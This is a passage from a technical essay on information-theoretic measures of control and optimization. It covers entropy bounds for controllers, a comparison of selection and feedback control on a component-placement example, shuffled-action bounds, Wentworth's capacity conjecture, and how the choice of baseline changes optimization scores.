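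For the bit, this means deliberately flipping it sometimes even when it is correct. The best controller flips a wrong bit at a rate of 2.33 and a correct one at a rate of 0.43. A controller that never flipped a correct bit could hold the same 0.7 by flipping wrong ones at a rate of 1.33. But it would need more information, because each flip would show with certainty that the bit had been wrong, and the task doesn't require that certainty.

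The second example is a particle that diffuses with diffusion constant D, so that its variance grows by 2D per unit time when nothing holds it. If the controller keeps its position normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the entropy on release rises at

½ × 2D/σ² = D/σ² nats per unit time.

Halving the error quadruples the required information rate but lowers the particle's entropy by only 1 bit. If D is 1 square millimetre per second, holding the particle to within 1 millimetre takes at least 1.44 bits per second, and holding it to within 0.1 millimetres takes at least 144 bits per second.

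Here the time-reversing controller pulls the particle towards the target with a strength proportional to the distance between them, and adds random motion as strong as the particle's own. Without the added random motion, the particle's exact position could be read from the pull at every instant, and the information rate would be infinite.

If small errors also grow on their own at rate a, the bound becomes a + D/σ². The first term is the data-rate threshold, and the second is the extra information needed to counteract noise. When σ is very large, the second term is negligible.

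### A curved landscape and swimming bacteria

Leighton and colleagues test the bound on a particle in a Mexican-hat potential, a landscape with a central bump surrounded by a circular valley. They first try to hold the particle on top of the bump. The data-rate theorem gives a threshold of 2 nats per unit time for this, which matters less than usual because the valley's outer wall stops the particle from running away. With no control, the particle's mean squared distance from the top is 1.58 in the paper's units. By their formula, 2 nats per unit time can reduce this to no less than 1, and 10 nats per unit time to no less than 0.41. In simulations, the time-reversing controller came close to the limit.

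They then choose a point in the valley as the target. This point is stable, so the data-rate theorem gives no useful bound, although holding the particle close to it still takes information. The new bound gives a full curve of precision against information, and the time-reversing controller reaches that curve at high information rates. They conjecture, but have not proved, that time reversal is near-optimal in general when the passive dynamics vary from place to place.

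A biological example is a microbe that swims at constant speed towards food while random knocks turn it off course. Performance is the fraction of its speed that carries it in the right direction. If the heading diffuses with constant D_r, the highest achievable fraction at low information rates is about the square root of (information rate)/(2D_r). Reaching a tenth of full speed towards the food requires an information rate of 0.02D_r nats per unit time, and reaching a fifth requires four times as much.

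The time-reversing controller reaches the limit at every information rate, but it steers by the full heading, which the bacteria can't sense. They typically measure only whether conditions are improving and how fast. *Escherichia coli* swims straight and then tumbles into a random new direction, a strategy that falls well short of the limit. Other species, including *Vibrio cholerae*, reverse direction instead. Reversing needs only this limited sense and no memory, but the paper proves that it can approach the limit as the information rate falls towards zero. Sensing the full heading or having a memory would therefore give no real advantage at very low rates.

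Leighton and colleagues suggest that evolution may have found the optimal strategy, because estimated information rates for bacterial navigation are only about 0.01 bits per second. This is plausible, but the estimate comes from work on *E. coli*, which tumbles.

The bound is less useful when the aim is to make a system more variable. Left alone, a particle in a spring-like trap has a variance of 1 in suitable units, and holding it at variance s gives a passive entropy rate of 1/s − 1. This rate is negative when s is above 1, because a released particle would become more predictable. The true minimum information rate is then zero, since the controller can add noise without measuring the particle. The bound also does not cover moving a system from one state to another by a deadline.

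### Sensor precision in a chaotic system

In a system that expands but has no noise of its own, greater precision need not require a higher rate. Touchette and Lloyd simulated control of the logistic map, xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ(1 − xₙ), which is chaotic for many values of r between about 3.57 and 4. Their controller used a method by Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, which makes small changes to r whenever x comes close to a target. The map leaves the target itself unchanged but moves nearby values away from it.

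They followed about 10,000 trajectories from different starting points and calculated the entropy of the positions from a histogram. Before control began, a tight cluster of trajectories spread out at a steady rate until it filled nearly all the available range. Afterward, the trajectories quickly gathered around the target, but some spread remained.

They predicted the remaining spread by balancing the entropy the map adds at each step against the information the sensor provides. The map adds λ nats per step on average, where λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate. A sensor that reports positions in cells of width w provides about ln(ε/w) nats when the trajectories are evenly spread over a width ε. In a steady state the information must at least match the added entropy, so ε must be at least e^λ × w.

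| Target | r | λ (bits per step) | Predicted least spread ÷ cell width | Stretching per step at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7218 | 3.5950 | 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| 0.7284 | 3.6825 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.68 |
| 0.7356 | 3.7825 | 0.59 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 0.7455 | 3.9290 | 0.79 | 1.73 | 1.93 |

For all four targets, the measured spread was slightly above the predicted minimum and grew roughly in proportion to the cell width. A sensor twice as fine therefore roughly halved the spread. The information needed per step stayed about the same, because it depends only on the ratio of the two widths. For the diffusing particle, halving the spread quadrupled the rate.

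Touchette and Lloyd attribute the small excess to their approximations, mainly treating λ as constant and the positions as evenly spread. The prediction may also be too low. The exponent λ is an average over the whole chaotic range, but a controlled trajectory stays near the target, where the map stretches small distances by a factor of r − 2. This factor, given in the last column, is larger than the predicted ratio in every case.

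They repeated the simulations with a sensor whose errors were normally distributed. The variance of the positions again grew in proportion to the variance of the sensor's errors, but it was well above the predicted minimum. They expected the excess because their controller corrected by the full reading, including the noise.

### Comparing a rate with a one-off selection

A selection is measured in bits, and continuing control is measured in bits per unit time. Comparing them requires choosing a time horizon for the control or a repetition rate for the selection.

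Suppose a machine drifts so that its error spreads from a range of 2 millimetres to 8 every minute, and an engineer corrects it back to 2 each time. Each correction reduces entropy by 2 bits and also has a KL divergence of 2 bits, so her corrections add up to 120 bits over an hour. A second engineer who picks the best of 16 designs once in that hour achieves a KL divergence of 2.65 bits. To match 120 bits, the second engineer would have to choose from 16 new designs about 45 times an hour.

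The order reverses if the observer measures only the final result. However long the controller has been running, its latest correction makes the machine 2 bits more precise than it would otherwise have been, which is less than 2.65 bits.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) takes a similar position on scores that divide bits of learning or control by the energy used. It treats these scores as comparable only when each report states its time horizon, what is reset between trials, how finely it divides the outcomes and which uses of energy it counts. For the two engineers, the reset rule determines whether a second round of selection starts from new designs or from the previous winner, and whether the machine drifts for a minute or an hour before anyone measures it.

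## Comparing a selector and a controller on the same task

Selection and control are easier to compare when each acts once, on the same machine. Suppose a machine drops a component onto a circuit board, near a target point. On each of two axes, the error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 4 millimetres. A selector makes 16 boards and ships the one whose component landed closest to the target. A controller makes one board, measuring the machine's aiming error just before the drop and shifting the board to compensate.

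### Two routes to the same distribution

With normal errors on two axes, the squared distance from the target follows an exponential distribution, here with a mean of 16 + 16 = 32. The chance that one component lands at a squared distance greater than t is e^(−t/32). All 16 land farther away than that with probability

(e^(−t/32))¹⁶ = e^(−t/2),

which is the formula for an exponential distribution with mean 2. The best board's direction from the target is still random, so its landing point is again normally distributed, with a variance of exactly 1 on each axis.

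The controller's sensor has a noise variance of 16/15 on each axis. The best gain for a proportional controller is then 16/(16 + 16/15) = 15/16, and correcting by that fraction of the reading also leaves a normal error with a variance of 1. Since the two final distributions are identical, any measure that depends only on the outcome and a shared baseline has to give the selector and the controller the same score. With the untouched machine as the baseline, the scores are:

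| Measure | Selector | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy reduction | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| KL divergence | 2.65 bits | 2.65 bits |
| Average tail score | 4.88 bits | 4.88 bits |

The entropy reduction is ½ log₂ 16 = 2 bits per axis. The KL divergence is smaller because the achieved outcomes lie near the target, where the baseline was densest, so the shift is −1.35 bits.

The entropy reduction equals log₂ n only because there are two axes. If the errors lay along a single line, the closest of 16 would still have a KL divergence of 2.65 bits, but its entropy reduction would be 3.36 bits.

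### Selection as the choice of an index

Touchette and Lloyd's model of control has a state, an action and a final state. Selection fits this model if the state is all 16 landing points and the action is the number of the board the selector ships. Her action doesn't move any of the landing points, but it depends on the state, so she counts as a closed-loop controller.

Russo and Zou (2015) treat selection in this way in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* An analyst runs m analyses on one dataset and reports the most striking result. That result tends to be exaggerated because the analyst's choice depends partly on noise. Russo and Zou measure this dependence by the mutual information between the index of the chosen analysis and the results of all m.

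If the index depends only on the results, this information equals the entropy of the index. Each of the 16 boards is equally likely to be the best, so the selector's index carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the landing points. The controller's sensor also supplies 4 bits, 2 for each axis. If the selector picked a board before seeing any of them, the index would carry no information. If it picked at random from the best four, the index would carry 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

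The index carries less than log₂ n bits if the candidates aren't equally likely to be the best. If one of 16 machines nearly always made the best board, the selector would nearly always choose it, and her choice would give little information about where the components landed on a given day.

Russo and Zou prove that if each result has normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the average exaggeration is at most σ√(2I), where I is the information in nats. For the best of 16 pure-noise results, I is 2.77 nats, so the limit is 2.35 standard deviations. The actual average is 1.77. The earlier limit of √(2D), where D is the KL divergence of 1.84 nats, gives 1.92 standard deviations. It is tighter because D can't exceed I in this comparison.

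### A bound that covers both

That inequality holds for control as well as selection. It uses the *shuffled-action baseline*, in which the controller takes the same actions at the same frequencies but independently of the state. In the notation used earlier, the actual process and the shuffled one have the joint distributions

actual: p(x, c) p(x′|x, c)

shuffled: p(x) p(c) p(x′|x, c).

The last factor is the same in both distributions, so it cancels when we divide one by the other. The ratio is then p(x, c)/(p(x)p(c)), so the KL divergence between the two joint distributions is the mutual information I(X;C).

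An observer who sees only the final state x′ has merged all the combinations of x and c that lead to it. Merging outcomes can't raise a KL divergence, a fact known as the *data-processing inequality*. So

D(actual x′ ‖ shuffled x′) ≤ I(X;C).

For the selector, shuffling means shipping a board at random, so her shuffled-action baseline is the output of the untouched machine. Her KL divergence is 2.65 bits and her information is 4 bits. They differ by 1.35 bits because someone who sees only the shipped board doesn't learn that the other 15 were all worse. If the shipped board has a squared distance of t, 15 random boards would all be worse with probability e^(−15t/32). Since t averages 2, −ln of this probability averages 15/16 nats, or 1.35 bits. The best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, is therefore the information in the index minus the part that can't be learned from the shipped board alone.

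Applying the controller's corrections in shuffled order is worse than applying none. His corrections have a variance of 15 on each axis, so applying them at random to errors with a variance of 16 raises the variance to 31. His KL divergence from that baseline is 3.56 bits, which is also below his 4 bits of information but well above the selector's score. The two tie only when the baseline is the untouched machine.

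### Comparison with the entropy theorem

Unlike Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, the shuffled-action bound does not require maximizing over starting distributions. In the 1,024-state system, observing one bit reduced entropy by an extra 5.5 bits. That system reaches the target state half the time with shuffled actions and always with the observed bit, so the KL divergence is 1 bit.

In some cases, the bound is also a better test than the entropy theorem of how much a controller must know. *Proof Explained*, a walkthrough of the theorem, also analyses the five-digit guessing game. In that game, the bound gives a higher figure than the theorem for a player who sees four digits. It also gives a positive figure for players who see fewer digits, for whom the theorem gives no positive figure.

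| Digits seen (= bits of information) | Least information implied by the entropy theorem (bits) | Least information implied by the shuffled-action bound (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.64 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.02 |

The advantage depends on the rules of the game. *Proof Explained* also considers a harsher version, in which a wrong guess replaces the string with a random one other than 00000. In this version, no blind guess can lower the entropy, and shuffled guesses leave all 32 strings equally likely. For a player who sees four digits, both methods imply the same 1.52 bits.

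The shuffled-action bound requires the observer to know more than the entropy theorem does. The theorem uses only the starting and final entropies and the properties of the equipment, while shuffling requires knowing how often the controller takes each action. *Proof Explained* warns that an observer who already knows the controller's actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly. But shuffling requires only the frequencies of the actions, which an observer may know without knowing which action went with which state.

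### What the equal scores hide

The selector makes 16 boards to ship one, while the controller makes only one board but needs a mechanism that can move it by the right amount. The scores in the table reflect neither requirement.

They also need different sensors. The calculation for the selector assumed that she could measure each landing point perfectly. Suppose she has to rank her boards using the controller's noisy sensor instead. The best reading of 16 has a variance of 16/15 on each axis, and the true position is 15/16 of the reading plus a leftover error with a variance of 1. Her final variance is

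(15/16)² × 16/15 + 1 = 1.94,

so her entropy reduction falls from 4 bits to 3.05. With a perfect sensor, on the other hand, the controller could remove the error completely, while the selector would still be left with a variance of 1.

Combining the two methods doesn't help if both rely on the same noisy readings. Suppose an engineer picks the aim with the smallest of 16 readings and then corrects it by 15/16 of that reading. The final variance is 1, the same as if the engineer had corrected a single aim. The correction uses all the information the reading gives about the error, and choosing a small reading doesn't reduce the error that remains.

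Selection and control differ most when the task has many axes. Suppose a product has independent errors on 20 axes, and the variance of each has to fall from 16 to 1. The controller needs 2 bits of sensing per axis, or 40 bits in total. The selector has to find a product that happens to be good on all 20 axes.

The number of candidates a selector needs for 40 bits of entropy reduction depends on how the errors are distributed. With uniformly distributed errors, k bits take 2ᵏ candidates, so 40 bits take about 1.1 trillion. For example, if each of 20 errors is spread evenly over 8 millimetres and has to fall in the central 2, a product passes with probability (1/4)²⁰, or once in 2⁴⁰ tries. With normally distributed errors, keeping the closest of about 430 million products brings the variance down to 1 on each axis.

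| Axes | Sensing needed by the controller (bits) | Candidates, normal errors | Information in the index, normal errors (bits) | Average candidates, uniform errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 8 | 111 | 6.8 | 256 |
| 10 | 20 | about 35,000 | 15.1 | about 1 million |
| 20 | 40 | about 430 million | 28.7 | about 1.1 trillion |

In both cases, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the KL divergence, not the entropy reduction. The two are equal when errors are uniform. With normal errors on 20 axes, the controller's entropy reduction is 40 bits but the KL divergence is only 26.5 bits, because a normal distribution is densest in the middle.

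Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove a general result of this kind in *The sample size required in importance sampling*. Importance sampling estimates averages under one distribution, p, using samples from another, q, and weights each sample by p/q. A reliable estimate needs roughly e^D samples, where D is the KL divergence of p from q in nats. For the 20 axes, this is about 93 million samples.

The estimate is rough because the log of p/q varies from one sample to the next. Here it typically varies by about 3 nats, which could change the required number by a factor of nearly 20 in either direction. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) notes that the well-known e^D threshold simplifies the original theorems, which include a term for this variation.

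On 20 axes, the selector's index carries 28.7 bits, while the controller senses 40 bits. Mutual information counts only the information that reaches the action, so the selector's figure leaves out the 430 million products she had to make and measure to produce it.

She needs far fewer candidates if she can select parts separately, as with the text selected in four parts. Suppose the 20 axes belong to ten components that she can pick independently, with two axes per component. Picking the best of 16 candidates for each component gives the same variance of 1 per axis and takes only 160 components in total.

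### Wentworth's conjecture

The shuffled-action bound suggests that each observed bit yields at most one bit of effect. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, conjectured something similar for a different measure of effect, which describes how well a system can steer towards whatever goal it is given.

Someone draws a goal at random and tells it to the system. The system observes something about its environment, then chooses an action based on both. Its score in bits is the mutual information between the goal and the outcome when it encodes goals as actions in the best possible way. A system that can reliably produce any of eight outcomes on request scores 3 bits. In communication theory, this score is a channel's *capacity*, with the goal as the message and the unknown part of the environment as noise. Wentworth conjectured that observing k bits about the noise could raise capacity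 by at most k bits.

In his simplest example, the action, the outcome and a hidden random variable are each one bit. The outcome is 0 if the action matches the hidden bit and 1 if it doesn't. If the system can't see the hidden bit, it can't influence the outcome's probabilities, so its capacity is zero. If it sees the bit, it can produce either outcome on request, so its capacity is 1 bit.

The conjectured rule also holds for a standard model of a noisy radio link, in which the receiver gets the transmitted signal plus normally distributed noise. Merhav (2020), in *On Error Exponents of Encoder–Assisted Communication Systems*, cites a result by Lapidoth and Marti for this model. A helper sees the noise and describes it to the sender, but not to the receiver. If the description uses R bits per transmitted symbol, capacity rises by exactly R. If the signal is as strong as the noise, capacity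 is 0.5 bits per symbol without help, and 3 bits of help per symbol raise it to 3.5.

The helper does best to describe a tiny fraction of the noise in great detail and ignore the rest. The sender subtracts the described noise in advance, so a few symbols arrive almost noise-free, and these symbols carry a large part of the message. Merhav finds that the help is essentially equivalent to a separate, error-free line that carries R bits per symbol.

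### The password counterexample

Wentworth then found a counterexample to his own conjecture. A random 50-bit password protects a channel that can carry a million-bit message. The sender submits a message and a guess at the password. The outcome is the message if the guess is right and zero otherwise.

A sender who doesn't know the password gets through once in 2⁵⁰ tries, so the capacity is about a million divided by 2⁵⁰, or roughly a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows it has a capacity of a million bits. Observing fifty bits therefore raises capacity by a million bits.

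Seeing even one bit can greatly increase a sender's capacity. Suppose a sender submits a million-digit binary number. If its last digit matches a hidden bit, the outcome is that number. Otherwise, the outcome is zero. A sender who can't see the hidden bit matches it half the time and has a capacity of about 500,000 bits. Seeing the hidden bit roughly doubles that capacity.

The shuffled-action bound still holds for the password, and the result is quite different. Take one fixed goal, a particular nonzero message that the sender wants to appear. A sender who knows the password succeeds every time. In the shuffled-action baseline, the sender submits the same message with a password unrelated to the real one, so the message appears with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence is

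log₂(1/2⁻⁵⁰) = 50 bits,

exactly the information that the action carries about the password.

The two figures differ because capacity counts how many goals can be reached. The password makes 2^1,000,000 messages available, and the log of that number is a million bits. Producing any one of them takes only 50 bits of observation.

The other million bits specify which message to send. If the baseline also drew the message at random, the same outcome would have a KL divergence of 1,000,050 bits. The bound would still hold, because the action carries a million bits about the goal as well as 50 about the password. The sender didn't get those million bits by observing the environment.

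One reader objected that a password is useful only to someone who also knows what it unlocks. A player who steals the login details of a rich account in an online game can do a lot with them only if they already know how the game works. I(X;C) leaves out this background knowledge because it measures only how much the action depends on the current state.

### Information about how the environment works

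*Proof Explained* raises the same issue about the entropy theorem. A controller may know the state perfectly and still choose badly because it doesn't know what its actions do. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) works out how much information about these effects an optimal policy contains.

The environment has n states, and an agent can take any of m actions in each. Each pair of state and action has its own probabilities of leading to each of the n states. An observer who doesn't know these probabilities starts by treating all possible environments as equally likely. The agent follows a fixed policy that assigns one action to each state, and it receives a reward that depends on its state.

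The observer then learns which policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues prove that this provides exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment. With ten states and four actions, it is 20 bits. The proof has three steps:

1. There are mⁿ possible policies. For any two of them, swapping the effects of the actions on which they differ turns an environment where the first is optimal into one where the second is. Swapping doesn't change the volume of a set of environments, so every policy is optimal in an equally large share of them.
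2. Ties are negligible. The difference in performance between two policies is a smooth enough function of the transition probabilities that it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For every pair of policies there is some environment where the two differ, which rules out the first possibility.
3. Learning the optimal policy therefore narrows the possible environments to a share of 1/mⁿ, which is worth log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits.

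This uses the same counting method as the selector's index. Choosing the best of m equally promising actions takes log₂ m bits, and the policy makes one such choice in each of n states.

The result holds for any reward that isn't the same in every state, whether the agent maximizes total reward over a fixed period, discounted reward or the long-run average. The size of the reward makes no difference. With two states, two actions and rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, the optimal policy carries 2 bits about the environment, the same as with rewards of 0.01 and 0.99.

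Those 2 bits can have a small effect even when the rewards are far apart. In the two-state case, the optimal policy always takes the action more likely to lead to the better state. Each action's probability of leading there is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy reaches the better state with the larger of two such probabilities, which averages 2/3. A policy unrelated to the environment would reach it half the time.

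Averaged over environments, the KL divergence for the next state is therefore only 0.08 bits. The optimal policy raises the expected reward on that step by a sixth of the gap between the two rewards. The increase is 0.163 when the rewards are 0.01 and 0.99, but less than 0.002 when they are 0.50 and 0.51.

The figure of n log₂ m is exact only if the observer has no reason to expect one action to work better than another. If the observer already knew that the first action usually worked best, learning that the optimal policy used it would be less informative. Harwood and colleagues also assume that the agent sees the full state, has no memory and never chooses at random.

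They do not establish how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain. In the example with rewards of 0.50 and 0.51, it need not contain any, because even a policy picked at random comes within 0.01 of the best possible average reward.

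## Choosing the baseline and seeing how it changes the ranking

The selector and the controller tied at 2.65 bits of KL divergence because they shared a baseline, the untouched machine. That machine drops components with a variance of 16 square millimetres on each of two axes, and the controller's corrections reduce this to 1. The table gives the controller's score, in bits, against several baselines that an engineer might reasonably choose, with his results the same in every row.

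| Baseline | KL divergence | Entropy reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched machine | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| Best blind control | 2.65 | 4.00 |
| His own corrections, shuffled | 3.56 | 4.95 |
| Controller switched off for one board | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Every point equally likely, 64-by-64 mm field | 7.91 | 7.91 |
| Every point equally likely, 128-by-128 mm field | 9.91 | 9.91 |
| Beliefs of an observer who expects a variance of 64 | 4.58 | 6.00 |

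### The untouched system

The untouched system is the right baseline for a factory owner who wants to know what she gets by paying for a selector or a controller. For selection, that system is the base policy. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) makes this baseline precise with a *reference agent*, which replaces the real agent and may do nothing. Running the reference agent in the same environment, from the same starting distribution, gives a distribution of outcomes at every time step, which can serve as the baseline.

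"Untouched" can still mean several things. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to be inaction, a default action, or how things stood beforehand. For an autopilot, the baseline could be an aircraft that nobody is flying or one that a pilot flies by hand. The autopilot achieves a great deal relative to the first, but perhaps very little relative to the second if the pilot is good.

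This baseline also counts fixed adjustments towards a controller's score. Suppose the machine is miscalibrated and components land 12 millimetres to the left on average, with the same scatter as before. If the controller still achieves a variance of 1 around the target, his KL divergence from the untouched machine is 9.14 bits. Of these, 6.49 bits come from removing the constant offset, which a technician could do with a single adjustment.

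### Blind and shuffled controllers

Measuring against the best blind control removes that credit. Here, that control shifts every board by 12 millimetres, and the real controller's score falls back to 2.65 bits. This is the right baseline for deciding whether to buy a sensor, because it isolates what the sensor adds.

The best blind action can be a poor baseline because it may outperform the controller. If a dice player may set the die down however he likes, he gets a 6 every time without looking. The dice controller, who rolls once and turns low faces over, sometimes gets a 4 or a 5, which the blind player never does. His KL divergence from the baseline is therefore infinite, entirely because he does worse. His entropy reduction is −1.585 bits, which at least shows that his results are less predictable than the blind player's.

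The shuffled-action baseline is suited to measuring how much the controller's knowledge of the state matters. A constant action scores zero because shuffling doesn't change it.

Shuffled corrections can do harm that no sensible engineer would allow, and avoiding it raises the controller's score. The landing-point controller gets 3.56 bits rather than 2.65 because his corrections, applied at random, would nearly double the variance. A clumsier controller can score higher still. If he has a perfect sensor but an unsteady mechanism that adds a random error of variance 1 to each correction, the components land exactly as before. But his shuffled corrections would produce a variance of 33 instead of 31, so his score rises to 3.65 bits.

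### Passive dynamics from the controlled state

When a controller runs continuously, the useful baseline is often the same system just after the controller is switched off. The passive entropy rate uses this baseline over an instant.

Suppose the machine's aim wanders, so that without corrections the variance on each axis grows by 1 with every board. One board after the controller stops, the variance is 2 and his score is 0.28 bits of KL divergence. After 15 boards the variance is 16 and the score is 2.65 bits, the same as before. After 30 boards the variance is 31 and the score is 3.56 bits.

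With this baseline, reaching a state that lasts by itself does not raise the score. Once a component is soldered in place, it stays there with or without a controller, so the score is zero however difficult the placement was. A controller that keeps a pencil balanced on its tip gets a positive score, even if nobody wants the pencil balanced.

Alex Altair proposes a related comparison in *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023). He runs the system from many possible starting conditions for the same length of time and averages how many bits of tail score it gains. A run's "counterfactual optimization" is its own gain minus that average. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl has a counterfactual optimization close to zero, because marbles released elsewhere in the bowl also roll to the bottom.

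Altair hoped that subtracting a default gain would also clarify whether a bottle cap is an optimizer. A commenter thought this was the wrong test, arguing that a bottle cap is not an optimizer because it stops holding water in when its surroundings change. The objection seems right, because the subtraction shows how unusual one run was but not how well the system would cope with a disturbance.

### Every outcome equally likely

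We can use a uniform baseline without specifying what a system would have done by itself. This lets us compare systems whose behavior without intervention would have nothing in common, such as a robot arm and a trained worker placing the same component.

On a field of 64 by 64 millimetres, a uniform landing point has an entropy of log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. The controller's landing points have an entropy of 4.09 bits, a reduction of 7.91 bits. The untouched machine already achieves a reduction of 3.91 bits, because its designers aimed it at the target. A uniform baseline therefore measures the effect of the whole installation, including everything people did before adding the controller.

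The score also depends on where the field ends. Doubling the length of its sides adds 2 bits, even though no component ever lands in the added area. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* similarly complained that Yudkowsky's original version, which counts outcomes, seemed to depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else.

A uniform baseline can also be defined in more than one way. If every distance from the target up to 32 millimetres is equally likely, rather than every point on the field, the controller scores only 3.64 bits. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* observes that people who call a target set "small" tacitly assume a uniform distribution. If the target covers less space than its surroundings but has a higher probability, moving into it isn't optimization, because it was likely to happen anyway.

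### An observer's beliefs without the agent

Yudkowsky's own baseline is what an observer would expect if no optimizer were present. An observer who expects the machine to scatter components with a variance of 64 assigns the controller 4.58 bits, while one who knows the true variance is 16 assigns 2.65 bits. This baseline is useful when nobody can run the system without the agent, but the result depends on what the observer expects.

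In *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023), Altair uses the example of a rocket carrying samples from a distant planet back to Earth to show how much such scores depend on the baseline. An observer who knows nothing might consider the samples equally likely to end up anywhere in the space around the two planets. One who knows how much fuel the rocket has might consider only outcomes that release that much energy, and one who also knows the launch site might consider only orbits that pass through it. If extra knowledge shrinks a uniform baseline to a thousandth of its former volume, and that volume still contains Earth, the score falls by about 10 bits. Altair concludes that there is not always a clear, objective way to measure optimization, because the answer depends on what one cares about measuring against.

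### A reversal between two machines

So far only one controller's score has changed. The ranking of two controllers can change as well.

Suppose a second factory has a finer machine that scatters components with a variance of 4 on each axis, and a controller that reduces this to 0.5. With the coarse machine, the controller and the selector who picks the best of 16 boards each end with a variance of 1.

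| Baseline and measure | Selector, coarse machine (bits) | Controller, fine machine (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own untouched machine, entropy reduction | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Its own untouched machine, KL divergence | 2.65 | 1.74 |
| The untouched coarse machine, entropy reduction | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| The untouched coarse machine, KL divergence | 2.65 | 3.60 |
| Uniform 64-by-64 mm field, either measure | 7.91 | 8.91 |

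The selector ranks above the fine machine's controller when each is measured from its own machine's baseline, but below it when both are measured from the same baseline. The fine machine starts with 2 bits less entropy because its variance is a quarter as large on each of two axes. Its controller removes 1 bit less than the selector does, so it still ends with 1 bit less entropy.

A manager awarding a bonus would want the first two rows of the table, since neither employee chose the machine, while a customer comparing the finished boards would want the last row. For the customer, a difference in bits is also more reliable than a ratio, which changes with the size of the field. On the 64-millimetre field, the fine machine's score is about 13 per cent higher. On the 128-millimetre field, both scores rise by 2 bits, so the fine machine's score is only 10 per cent higher, but the difference is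 still 1 bit.

When two systems share a baseline q, their ranking by entropy reduction doesn't depend on which baseline is chosen, because H(q) is the same for both and cancels out. Rankings by KL divergence or tail score can depend on that choice. In the earlier example, where managers made every train either punctual or late, KL divergence gave the larger score to whichever result had been rarer.

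*Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes an agent that reaches its best state half the time and its third-best state the other half. Under tail scores, the choice of baseline can determine whether this variable agent ranks above a steady one that always reaches the second-best of four states. If the four states are equally likely under the baseline, the variable agent averages 1.21 bits and the steady one scores 1. If the baseline instead gives the best and second-best states probabilities of 5 per cent each, the third-best 80 per cent and the worst 10 per cent, the variable agent averages 2.24 bits and the steady one scores 3.32, because the baseline now makes reaching either of the top two states unlikely.

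### Why a better base policy leaves fewer bits to gain

Base policies change too, most obviously when a company replaces one model with a better one. The table shows the KL divergence of reaching a 99 per cent success rate from different starting rates, and how many draws best-of-n needs to get there if the selector can recognise a success.

| Success rate of the base policy | KL divergence of reaching 99% (bits) | Draws needed |
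|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.50 | 459 |
| 50% | 0.92 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 2 |

All three selectors end up equally reliable, so a buyer who sees only the results can't tell them apart. But the one that starts at 1 per cent contributes about seven times as many bits of selection as the one that starts at 50 per cent. The score depends on the starting point, so a fall from one year to the next may mean that the selector has got worse or that the base policy has got better.

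When scores are continuous and selection uses ranks, a better base policy doesn't change the number of bits. If an engineer replaces her design program with a far better one and keeps shipping the best of 16 designs, she still gets 2.65 bits.

Yudkowsky describes a similar effect in how people judge solutions. A solution that a person finds obvious already has a high probability in their baseline, so it seems to need little optimization, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. In 2008 he wrote that many people thought AI had made no progress partly because they were comparing programs with what any human can do rather than with random noise.

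The baseline can also affect how many achievements we count. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Someone impressed that the program was written will find all its wins together no more impressive than the program itself. Against a baseline of random moves, every game is a new achievement with its own bits.

### Adding up steps

Suppose one team raises a model's success rate from 1 to 50 per cent and a second team raises it from 50 to 99. If each team measures from its own starting point, the KL divergence is 2.33 bits for the first team and 0.92 for the second, for a total of 3.25. The KL divergence for the whole change from 1 to 99 per cent is 6.50 bits, twice that total.

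Entropy reductions don't have this problem. Suppose a machine's landing points have a variance of 256 on each of two axes. One adjustment reduces both variances to 16, and another reduces them to 1.

| Step | Entropy reduction (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 to 16 | 4.00 | 2.65 |
| 16 to 1 | 4.00 | 2.65 |
| Sum of the two steps | 8.00 | 5.29 |
| 256 to 1 directly | 8.00 | 6.56 |

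Entropy reductions add because each is a difference between two numbers, and the intermediate entropy cancels:

[H(q₀) − H(q₁)] + [H(q₁) − H(p)] = H(q₀) − H(p).

Here q₀ is the original distribution and q₁ the intermediate one. For KL divergence, the corresponding identity is

D(p‖q₀) = D(p‖q₁) + E_p[log(q₁/q₀)].

The last term resembles the KL divergence of the first step, but it averages over the final outcomes instead of the intermediate ones. The first adjustment makes landing points at the target 16 times as dense, a gain of 4 bits, and makes distant ones rarer. The gain averages 2.65 bits over the landing points that the first adjustment produces, and 3.92 bits over the final landing points, nearly all of which are close to the target. Adding the second step's 2.65 bits to the 3.92 gives 6.56 bits, with the difference due to rounding.

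Selection behaves in the same way. If a selector picks the best board from each of 16 batches of 16, and then picks the best of the 16 winners, she has picked the best of 256. Each round of selection measures 2.65 bits with the previous round as the baseline, and picking the best of 256 measures 6.56 bits with the original machine as the baseline.

The KL divergences of successive changes can also add up to more than the KL divergence of the overall change. If one person turns a fair coin into one that lands heads nine times in ten, and another makes it fair again, their KL divergences are 0.53 and 0.74 bits. These add up to 1.27 bits, even though the coin ends up unchanged. Their entropy reductions are 0.53 and −0.53 bits, which correctly add up to zero.

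KL divergences do add across a series of filters. If one inspector accepts the best quarter of boards and a colleague accepts the best quarter of those, each produces 2 bits, and the boards that pass both are the best sixteenth, which is 4 bits.

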